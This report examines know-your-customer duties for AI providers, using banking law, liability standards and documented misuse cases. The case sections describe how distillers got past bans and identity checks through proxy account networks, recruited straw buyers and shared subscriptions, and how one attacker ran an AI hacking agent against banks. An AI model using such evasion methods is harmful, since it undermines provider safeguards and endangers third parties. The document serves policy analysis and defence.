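# Know-your-customer duties for providers of powerful AI models and agents

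## What is a know-your-customer duty, and what would it ask of an AI provider?

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty is a legal obligation on a business to identify its customers, assess the risk each one poses, monitor them, and refuse or report some of them. Banks have had this duty for decades, mainly to combat money laundering. Researchers and at least one large technology company, Microsoft, have proposed a similar duty for the AI industry. The version that covers access to finished models would apply to providers, the companies that offer access to models they have developed, and perhaps to businesses that resell this access. Customers use a model through a chat application or an API, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Many also run agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks for a person or organisation.

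The argument for checking customers is that the same capability can serve opposite ends. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a security firm that looks for flaws in a bank's software so that the bank can fix them. An unknown group in North Korea might want the same help. The provider often can't tell the two apart from the wording of a request, so it would need to know something about who is asking.

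### From the bank account to the AI account

In the United States, the duty grew out of the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Egan and Heim (2023) recount in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that regulators did not enforce the act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid being reported. In 1989 the G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards that countries write into their own laws. Its *Recommendation 10*, available from its Caribbean sister body (CFATF), contains the international standard for what the FATF calls customer due diligence.

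Before a US bank opens an account for an individual, it must collect the person's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, according to the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations. The bank then has a reasonable time to verify the customer's identity. It may check a passport or driving licence, or compare the customer's answers with a credit agency's records or a public database. Its procedures must let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is.

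An AI provider could copy both steps almost unchanged. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was preparing to ask some users for a government document and sometimes a selfie. But *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, classes what these companies run as authenticated account identity and explicitly not as full regulatory KYC. Nearly all AI customers sign up remotely, and CFATF's text allows a bank to verify remote customers late if it limits what they can do in the meantime. The obvious equivalent for an AI provider is a low usage cap until the check clears.

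When the customer is a company, the bank must also find the beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately owns or controls it, even if other companies stand in between. One US definition, which Egan and Heim quote from a reporting rule for companies, covers any individual who exercises substantial control or holds at least 25 percent. Until February 2026, US banks had to repeat this search each time a company opened another account. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the Act, then required it only when a company opens its first account, when the bank knows facts that cast reasonable doubt on the old information, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports that the bureau proposed writing this relief into the rule itself in November 2026. For an AI provider, the search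 would matter most with API accounts, where the applicant may be a young firm with no track record and an unknown owner.

The bank also asks what the account is for and uses the answer to rate the risk. CFATF's text lists factors that raise the rating, such as nominee shareholders, an ownership structure too complicated for the business, and money from unknown third parties. Listed companies and public administrations rate lower and may get a lighter check. An AI provider would ask what the customer means to build, and its rating would have to depend heavily on which capabilities the customer wants. But a stated purpose is easy to invent, and Egan and Heim concede that a cloud company may struggle to verify the statements it collects.

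In monitoring, the bank compares later transactions with the customer's stated purpose. A florist that starts receiving large transfers from abroad no longer fits its profile. The same is true of a tutoring company whose requests to a model change from algebra to breaking into servers. Monitoring prompts is more intrusive than monitoring payments, because a payment record contains an amount and a counterparty, while a prompt may contain a medical history or a firm's source code.

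A bank should also have written procedures for cases where it cannot form a reasonable belief that it knows who a customer is. These should cover when to turn the customer away, what the customer may do while checks continue, when to close the account, and when to file a suspicious activity report with the government. The FATF's standards forbid the bank to tell a customer about a report. The bank also compares customers with official lists of terrorists, and it keeps their identifying details for five years after the account closes.

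An AI provider can already refuse or close an account under its own terms, but a duty to keep records and report suspicious activity would need new law. Ansari notes that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Legislators would have to decide whether a five-year record-keeping rule should cover only the customer's identity or the prompts as well. An agency would have to receive the reports, and someone would have to define what counts as suspicious. Reporting has a narrow precedent in AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which says in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it may report apparent child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house for such material.

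### Who can see the customer

All of this assumes that the business deals directly with its customer, but an AI developer often does not. Between the developer and the person using the model there may be a reseller and a company that has built an application on the model. A reseller is any business that resells access to another company's model, including cloud platforms and aggregators that offer many models through one account.

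| Position in the chain | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's abilities and weak points; accounts and requests on its own API | Who stands behind a platform's or reseller's traffic |
| Cloud platform | The account holder, the payment, the volume; the requests, if it keeps them | The account holder's own users |
| Reseller or aggregator | Its own customers and the requests it forwards | What those customers' users are doing |
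| Application builder | Its users and what they do in the application | Dangerous abilities that the developer found in testing |
| Final user | The real purpose | Nearly everything upstream |

When AWS sells other developers' models through its Amazon Bedrock service, knowledge about the model and its use is split between AWS and the developer. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS's *Data retention* says that AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, because the developer requires such a review as a condition of access. The content does not go to the developer, though it nearly did. InfoQ (2026) covered a dispute in June over sharing this data with Anthropic, in which the security researcher Chris Farris argued that Bedrock's whole value lay in being a neutral intermediary between companies and model providers. The developer therefore sees none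 of this traffic, although it knows most about what the model can do, and AWS holds the traffic but knows only the account holder. AWS makes account holders responsible for what their own users type. If it suspects a violation, it may email the account holder questions, and it may suspend an account that does not answer.

This applies beyond Amazon. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes the whole industry as a chain in which no party necessarily sees what the others are doing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that users know best how they will use a system but may not know about faults that others found further up the chain. A duty on any single party therefore provides only part of the information. Unauthorised resellers, or transfer stations, reduce it further by forwarding requests through accounts that hide the real user.

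### Renting chips and using a model

Much of the early writing on KYC for AI concerned a different customer, the company that rents computing power to train its own model. Egan and Heim proposed that US cloud companies check every customer whose computation passed a threshold, set at about the number of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. The cloud company would establish who owned the customer, ask what the computation was for, watch for usage that did not fit that purpose, and report high-risk cases to the government. Because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, they could work out a customer's total computation without looking at its data. In 2023 the threshold would have covered a handful of models. The Biden administration proposed a related rule that would require cloud companies to find out whether foreign customers were using US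 data centres to train AI, according to ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers*.

After US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, people split their money across days and accounts, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim expected cloud customers to try something similar, since a developer could split a training project into pieces that each stay under the compute threshold. They therefore wanted cloud companies to share information with one another.

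The chip-hour method leaves out the use of finished models and does not carry over to it easily. According to Ansari, training customers are few, large and easy to identify, and they commit to long jobs, whereas customers of a finished model send huge numbers of small requests, many of them written by software. The amount of computation does not show which requests are dangerous, because a short exchange about a pathogen can matter more than a million product descriptions. A check on model users therefore has to cover far more people and look at what they do, which the chip-hour method avoided.

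### How a check fails, and who answers for it

A bad customer can get past a KYC check in three ways. The first is a false identity, where the customer shows forged or stolen papers. Better verification is the remedy. The second is a straw purchase, where an acceptable buyer opens the account for someone who is barred or wants to stay hidden. The buyer's passport is genuine and the selfie matches, so even a perfect identity check would approve the buyer. The third is diversion, where the sale is lawful but the access later goes to a user or a use that nobody approved. For example, an employee might lend out the company's access key, or a security firm with permission to test its clients' systems might start attacking strangers' systems.

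Banking rules cover more than identity documents. CFATF's text requires banks to identify anyone who acts for a customer and confirm that this person is authorised to do so. It also treats a material change in how an account is used as a reason to doubt the earlier check. The rule on authority helps against a go-between who admits to acting for someone else, and it would suit an AI agent that opens accounts for its owner. But a straw buyer hides the arrangement, so only behaviour can reveal it, as with most diversion.

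Suppose a customer with an expertly forged passport passes the check and uses a model to break into a hospital's network. Whether the provider is liable depends on the standard the law sets. Under strict liability, the provider is liable however careful it was. Under negligence, a court or regulator asks whether the provider took reasonable care, and would probably find that it did if the forgery was very good. Under a knowledge standard, the provider is liable only if it knew whom it was serving or, in some versions, deliberately ignored plain signs.

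US bank rules use different standards for different duties. The "reasonable belief" test depends on the quality of the bank's procedures, so a bank that falls for a good forgery has not necessarily broken the rule. The duty to recheck a company's owners depends on whether the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on them.

The choice of liability standard affects how a provider behaves before any case reaches court. Strict liability encourages providers to spend money on checks, but also to turn away anyone who is hard to verify. A pure knowledge standard discourages monitoring, since a provider that monitors nothing learns nothing it could be held liable for. Lawmakers can address this with red flags, which are signs in a transaction that oblige the seller to inquire further. A negligence standard leaves providers unsure how much care is enough. A safe harbour, which protects a company that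 has taken specified precautions, removes that uncertainty, but companies may take only the listed precautions.

### Why most flags land on honest customers

Checks also wrongly flag honest customers, and when bad customers are rare, this happens far more often than missing a bad one. In a made-up example, a provider has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are bad. Its check catches 90 percent of the bad customers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, which would be a good record for a screening test. The check flags 90 bad customers and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged customers is bad.

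The reason is easiest to see in odds. Before the check, the odds that a customer is bad are 100 to 999,900, or about 1 to 10,000. A flag is 90 times as likely for a bad customer as for an honest one (90 percent against 1 percent), so it raises the odds 90-fold, to about 1 to 111. That is still far too low to justify closing an account.

The provider could also use a behavioural signal, such as requests that do not fit the stated purpose. We assume this signal is exactly as accurate as the identity check and that its errors are independent of the check's.

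| Rule for flagging | Bad customers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both signals must fire | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Either signal is enough | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

Requiring both multiplies the odds that a flag is right by 90 again, so nearly half the flags are right. However, nine more bad customers are missed.

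Assuming that the two signals are independent is generous, because the same honest customer may well trigger both. A security researcher who works abroad, for example, can have unusual identity documents and write alarming prompts. If the behavioural signal wrongly fires for 20 percent of the honest customers whom the identity check has already flagged, about 2,000 of them remain flagged by both, and the share of correct flags drops to 4 percent. Straw buyers also break the assumption. Their documents are in order, so the identity check does not flag them, and a rule that requires both signals lets them all through. A provider that worries about straw buyers has to either act on behaviour alone, with all the false alarms this brings, or make its response to a single flag mild enough for honest customers to tolerate, such as a question or a lower limit.

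A provider can also check fewer people. Suppose only 20,000 of the million customers ask for the riskiest capabilities, and 80 of the 100 bad customers are among them. Running the original identity check on only this group would flag 72 bad customers and about 199 honest ones, so more than a quarter of the flags would be right, even without any behavioural signal. The 20 bad customers outside the group would go unchecked, which is tolerable only if the capabilities left open to everyone cannot be used to do much harm.

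## Who has misused access to AI models, and would an identity check have stopped them?

Some cases of misuse are documented well enough to examine who the user was, how they got access, how they were detected, and whether verifying their identity would have changed the outcome. The largest cases involved companies copying a rival's model, while others involved hackers using models to break into other people's systems.

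### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model against the competitor's terms. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for a little over 150,000.

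Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so it would have refused the three companies at sign-up if they had identified themselves truthfully. They instead used commercial proxy services, which run large networks of fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's own API and on cloud platforms. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

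Individual prompts often looked harmless. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. The campaigns were recognizable because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also synchronized their traffic and shared payment methods.

Anthropic used IP addresses and technical details attached to the requests to identify the companies behind the accounts. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

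So clues about identity mattered a good deal, but a sign-up check would have missed most of them. A passport check would have given Anthropic the name of whoever opened the account, while the useful traces came from the people who used it. The shared payment methods are an exception, because a provider that compares payment details across accounts could find a cluster like DeepSeek's before anyone typed a prompt.

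In a letter of 10 June to two US senators, Anthropic then accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of a larger distillation campaign, which ran from 22 April to 5 June. The campaign targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that it produced 28.8 million exchanges through "almost 25,000" fraudulent accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) puts the number of accounts at more than 25,000.

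The campaign's 28.8 million exchanges, spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, average about 1,150 per account, or roughly 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily send that many. Usage may have been uneven, with a few very busy accounts and many idle ones, but a typical account need not have looked odd on its own. A provider that examines customers one at a time could approve nearly all of them.

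It is unclear whether verified identities would have kept Alibaba out. Uren draws on a profile of the Chinese grey market that Zilan Qian wrote for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Sellers there already have to get past barriers such as phone verification, foreign payment cards and live biometric checks. They generate fake IDs, and where these fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people as straw buyers, who complete the verification in person. This shows that determined sellers can beat checks, but Uren does not show how many of the 25,000 accounts had passed a check of this kind, or how many accounts the checks prevented.

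An identity check would probably have hindered the Alibaba campaign mainly by raising its cost. Suppose each recruited person cost a seller $50, an invented price. The 25,000 accounts would then cost $1.25 million, or a little over four cents per exchange, which a large company could afford. Finding that many willing people in six weeks, and replacing each one after a ban, would be harder than paying them. Anthropic evidently thinks verification does some good, since it responded to the February campaigns by tightening checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. A universal check might have made the Alibaba campaign slower and smaller, but it probably would not have prevented it altogether.

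### The September advisory and the Chinese reply

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), also made this accusation in a joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

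The requests travelled through the developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators that strip out details about the user, and transfer stations. If one route closed, automated systems switched to another. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Sharing accounts is an ordinary form of diversion, since one person can pass the identity check and a whole office can then use the account. According to the agencies, MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its own everyday software work.

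The agencies recommended three immediate actions to US AI companies:

1. Detect anomalous prompts, accounts and networks. Warning signs include new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large business would.
2. Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data they collect is worth less.
3. Share intelligence among model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, because a campaign spread across several of them may look small to each.

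All three apply to accounts that are already open. The third would help close the gap in knowledge between developers and cloud platforms. The second worries us more because honest customers are often flagged. A customer who quietly receives worse answers may never know and may use them, whereas one whose account is closed by mistake can at least complain.

The advisory is more detailed than the earlier accusations, but its list of distilled models cannot be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both US models came out in the second half of 2025, and R1 came out at the start of that year. The error does not clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's model-by-model lists.

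DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer requests for comment from the Associated Press (2026), but Chinese officials have responded to the accusations. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson calls them groundless and without legal basis, describes distillation as a common and neutral technique, and says some US firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson also threatens countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears".

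The Commerce Ministry had taken a similar position in July, after US officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's new Kimi K3 model. According to its translators, the ministry's statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, both denies that Chinese companies distilled US models and argues that everyone distils. When Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in June, the company did not respond to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

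The doubts about Anthropic's motives in these replies are reasonable, because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the same post to argue for export controls on chips. But defending distillation as a technique does not rebut the accusation most relevant to customer checks, that the companies gained access through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts.

### The break-ins at South Korean financial firms

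Hackers pose a different problem, because one person with one account may be enough to cause serious harm. Between late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several South Korean financial institutions, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). Shinhan Bank reported that about 25,000 customers' personal information was compromised. Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, cites regulators' total of 16 firms and roughly 100,000 people affected, though the same attacker may not be responsible for all of the breaches.

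The US security firm CrowdStrike traced the attacker's servers and published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The suspect is probably a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). The main tool was ARTEX, a free Chinese agent that automates penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points, normally with the owner's permission). ARTEX has no model of its own, so it must connect to an outside one.

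Adam Meyers, who runs the CrowdStrike team, told Moon that the attacker was relatively unskilled. When asked what the AI had made possible, he said, "All of it." The tools found and exploited flaws in websites, which used to require a specialist. Meyers also blamed the firms, several of which had poorly protected their systems for employees and loan brokers.

Which companies' models the attacker used is less clear. ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model, which the attacker probably reached through a reseller, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which relays reporting by BleepingComputer. The attacker also ran Claude Code sessions, but at least some of these apparently used models from Z.AI and Grok's developer instead of Claude. The use of Claude Code therefore does not establish that every session involved Anthropic's model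 or an Anthropic account.

The attacker had left folders of session histories and configuration files open on the internet. In one session the attacker asked for a security researcher's CV and supplied an age, education, Telegram account and home city. CrowdStrike thinks these details are probably real. A man who answered the phone at a number in its report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter.

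Avis (2026), in the opinion newsletter *Papers at the Front Door*, argues that an identity register would have done no better at finding this attacker. That seems right for this case, but it depends on the attacker having carelessly left a folder open, and the next one may not. A register could also deter attackers, whether or not it helps trace them.

Still, an identity check alone would probably not have stopped these attacks. A strict check at Anthropic would have turned away a customer in Guangdong, but that customer had at least three other models to use. DeepSeek is a Chinese company with no evident reason to refuse a Chinese customer with genuine papers. Even if DeepSeek had recorded every customer's passport, it would have identified the reseller rather than the attacker, and South Korean police would have needed Chinese cooperation to see the records.

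Monitoring would have been more likely than an identity check to stop this attack. According to CrowdStrike, the attacker asked Claude where hackers usually sell Korean data and wanted help finding Telegram groups that trade in it. Few honest customers would ask for both while scanning banks' systems for flaws, so a provider that saw the whole session could have stopped it without knowing the user's identity.

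A provider that opens its hacking capabilities only to verified security researchers will receive CVs like this one, some written by an AI and submitted under a real name. It would have to verify the applicant's work as well as their passport.

### Models without a provider, and biology

Some state hackers may not need an account with an AI provider. The South Korean security firm Genians found multiple signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had experimented with AI tools, including models that run locally. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, without a provider that could check their identity. Genians also found signs of Cursor, a commercial AI code editor. If Kimsuky had given its real identity, a check would presumably have kept it from buying Cursor, but a North Korean intelligence operation is unlikely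 to do that.

In its February post, Anthropic presents biological misuse as a future risk and describes no actual attempts. It argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop bioweapons, so copying could spread dangerous abilities without protection. The South Korean case slightly supports the general argument, since the attacker relied on models from two companies accused of distillation. But the attacker also used Grok, and the case provides no evidence about biological misuse.

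Someone who wanted help with a pathogen would also be harder to catch by the methods that exposed the distillers. They might need only a few conversations, so there would be no mass of repeated prompts or cluster of accounts to find. Checking in advance that the customer works at a real laboratory would therefore matter more. That check would keep out people without credentials, but not a laboratory scientist who intended harm.

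### How the cases came to light

| Case | What gave it away | Type of evidence | Effect of a verified identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Synchronised traffic and shared payments; request details led to researchers | Behaviour and identity data | Probably slower and dearer |
| Moonshot | Request details matched senior staff's public profiles | Mainly identity data | Probably slower and dearer |
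| MiniMax | Request details, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans | Behaviour and identity data | Probably slower and dearer |
| Alibaba | Anthropic reported it; probably the same mix as in February | Probably behaviour and identity data | Probably slower and smaller |
| South Korean firms | CrowdStrike found the attacker's open folders | The attacker's own error | Little, with other models available |
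| Kimsuky | Genians studied the group's attacks | Outside investigation | None for local models |

Outside tips played a small part in these cases. In some of the February cases, industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms confirmed Anthropic's conclusions. No case began with a suspicious passport, and investigators pieced together nearly all of the identity data in the table afterwards.

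That partly reflects which cases become public. Only detected misuse can be reported, and the company concerned usually decides whether to publish it. Anthropic had a commercial interest in exposing its rivals, and CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks it describes. A provider would have less reason to publicize an embarrassing failure of its own checks.

The selection also distorts any comparison between identity checks and monitoring. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who want to misuse a model, the identity check at sign-up turns away 60, monitoring later catches 25, and 15 behave normally enough to go unnoticed. The provider then publishes the 25 cases that monitoring caught. Readers don't see the 60 people who were stopped before they could become cases, or the 15 who went unnoticed, so monitoring appears to catch everyone when it caught 25 of the 40 who got in.

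## What do AI companies and the law require now?

Anthropic and OpenAI ask some customers for identity documents, mostly by choice. US law regulates chips in foreign data centres much more closely than access to finished models. No general US law requires a provider to find out who its users are, although in June 2026 the government issued an order that Anthropic could not have applied selectively without knowing who its users were.

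### Documents and owners at Anthropic

Most people can open a Claude account without showing ID. According to Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. Users then need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, screenshots or digital licences. An outside firm, Persona, collects and stores the images, and Anthropic's staff can view them on Persona's systems, for instance to review an appeal.

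Anthropic began these checks in April 2026 and added them to its privacy policy from 8 July. According to a spokesperson cited in SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), the checks are for a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and they give those users a way to appeal. Under the policy, according to ifeng's *Anthropic更新隐私政策，部分Claude用户需上传证件完成身份核验* (2026), Anthropic reserves the right to ask for documents to confirm who creates and manages an account, enforce its terms, investigate fraud and deal with security risks. The spokesperson was describing how Anthropic used this power in June, but the policy's wording already allows it to check far more people.

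The July change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business customers, according to it-daily's *Claude Users Face Mandatory ID Verification*. Anthropic has since added instructions for organisations to its help page. An organisation gives its legal name, address and business registration number, and the person acting for it shows their own photo ID.

That list does not include the organisation's owners, although ownership can disqualify a company from using Claude. Anthropic already refused companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies that such firms own, wherever they operate. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that Anthropic did so because foreign subsidiaries could use its technology to further military applications. According to RTÉ, the ban applies when companies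 in unsupported regions own more than 50 percent of a firm, directly or indirectly. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the firms likely to be affected.

This test is looser than the one US banks apply, which covers anyone who owns at least 25 percent. It also needs a rule for chains of companies. For example, a hypothetical Beijing company owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 percent of a Berlin start-up. If the stakes are multiplied, the Beijing company owns 36 percent of the start-up, and the start-up may use Claude. If a majority owner counts as the owner of everything beneath it, as under the US Treasury's sanctions rules, the start-up is barred. Anthropic's terms apparently also cover overseas companies "controlled from" unsupported areas, in the words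 of EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), which points to the second reading.

Anthropic could use the registration number to look up the owners itself, but company registers differ in how much they record about owners, and the search can end at a holding company in a secretive jurisdiction. If a customer hides its parent, Anthropic can enforce the bar only if it learns about the parent some other way.

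According to EconoTimes, eligibility under the policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 depends on location and company ownership. A passport shows citizenship but is poor evidence of where someone lives. Yet in Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), individual users report that Anthropic blocked them after they verified themselves with Russian documents. Some holders of Chinese passports said they kept their accounts, but one reported passing a review on 31 October and losing the account after a second review on 12 November. Russian outlets reported a new ban on employees of Russian companies that week, but the rule was a year old, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026).

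Anthropic may be using the passport to infer the user's location, or it may have had other evidence, such as where the person logged in. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page lists "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for a ban after verification, which fits either explanation. Users' reports can't show which is right, and as of 12 November Anthropic had not published how many checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed.

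Anthropic has limited its strongest hacking capabilities to customers who have passed extra checks, an approach called trusted access. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic chose them for what they do and what they maintain. This test is much more demanding than a passport check and works only for a short list of customers.

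Such checks cost a provider money. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史* reports from Anthropic's share prospectus that 5 to 7 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion of about $33 billion, came from customers it later found had breached its usage policies or commercial terms. The figure covers breaches of every kind, so it does not measure hidden demand from China, although TMTPost's writer thinks Chinese users supplied a good part of it. It shows how much a provider can earn from bad customers before it closes their accounts. A company that checks earlier gives up some of that income, and if its competitors don't check, some of the customers will go to them. This is probably the best commercial argument for making the checks a legal duty.

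Anthropic has nevertheless kept tightening its controls. In July, it stepped up detection after reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had accessed Claude through overseas entities and cloud services (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*).

### OpenAI, Google and a company that asks for less

OpenAI checks ordinary ChatGPT users mainly for age. *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a model introduced in January 2026 that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age and active hours. An adult misclassified as under 18 can lift the resulting restrictions with a photo ID and a live selfie, again through Persona. OpenAI learns only that the person is an adult, not their name, so the check would be of little use in tracing an attacker.

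OpenAI's rules for its API are stricter. An organisation that wants the more advanced models must have someone verify with a physical identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit raises costs for grey-market sellers of bulk accounts, but they already recruit real people to complete such checks, so Huxiu is too optimistic in thinking that it cuts off the trade entirely. If each of the roughly 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign against Claude had needed its own verified organisation under OpenAI's rule, the operators would have needed about 25,000 different documents, because the campaign lasted 45 days and no document could have been used twice.

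OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security work, in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply for a whole team, in which case OpenAI presumably relies on the employer to know its own staff. Members should meet fewer refusals when they do defensive work that looks like an attack, but OpenAI still forbids them to steal data, deploy malware or test systems without permission. OpenAI announced a smaller special access programme for biology with GPT-5 in August 2025. Under it, vetted life-science customers could use a less restricted version of the model, for example to work on defences against biological attack.

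Google relies more on the customer's location and on its terms of service. It offers its AI services only in certain places and forbids customers from distilling its models. It acknowledged to the Financial Times that geographical limits alone do not stop sophisticated actors.

Any customer checks on DeepSeek's own API are easier to avoid than the other companies' checks, because its main models are open-weight and people can use them without that API.

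### The sales to Singapore

In July 2026 the Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and both OpenAI and Google confirmed it. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies it accuses of links to the Chinese military. Alibaba is challenging its listing in a US court.

OpenAI and Google's sales of AI access to blacklisted Chinese firms were legal. US export controls applied to particular entities and places, and Singapore was not a restricted place, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). The 1260H list does not forbid American companies from selling to the firms on it. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) treats the legality as the real problem, as does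 Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official at the Council on Foreign Relations. He argues that companies based in China should not have access to the most advanced models, regardless of where they log in.

OpenAI defended the sales. It blocks direct access from mainland China but serves certain Chinese-owned companies in countries where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told the newspaper. In June it had suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba after detecting suspected distillation, and reported the matter to the US government, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*.

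OpenAI and Google knew that these customers were Chinese-owned and decided to serve them, whereas Anthropic would have refused them. A KYC duty that only required providers to identify customers would not have affected these sales. Someone also has to decide which customers to refuse, and in July 2026 American companies were each making that decision for themselves.

OpenAI's policy has some merit, because a customer that trades under its own name has an account to lose, and the provider knows which account to check when the traffic changes. Anthropic's ban left Alibaba no way to use its models openly, and Anthropic says that Alibaba's operators then gained access through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. But the comparison between the two companies is weak, because the reports do not say whether the users OpenAI suspended were the declared Singapore customers or people who had hidden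 their connection to Alibaba. If they had hidden it, OpenAI had the same problem as Anthropic, despite its more open policy.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

The United States came closest to a KYC rule for computing in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), carried out an executive order on foreign hackers who rent American servers, which President Trump had signed on 19 January 2021. The Biden administration added the reporting of foreign customers who train large AI models.

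Each cloud company would have had to write a customer identification programme, much as a bank does, setting out how it collects identifying information from customers, verifies the identities of foreign ones, stores the records and tells customers about disclosures. Because a company can't know which customers are foreign without asking, in practice every customer would have had to give some information. Rapa and Evans note in *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule* that the duties would have extended to foreign resellers of US cloud services.

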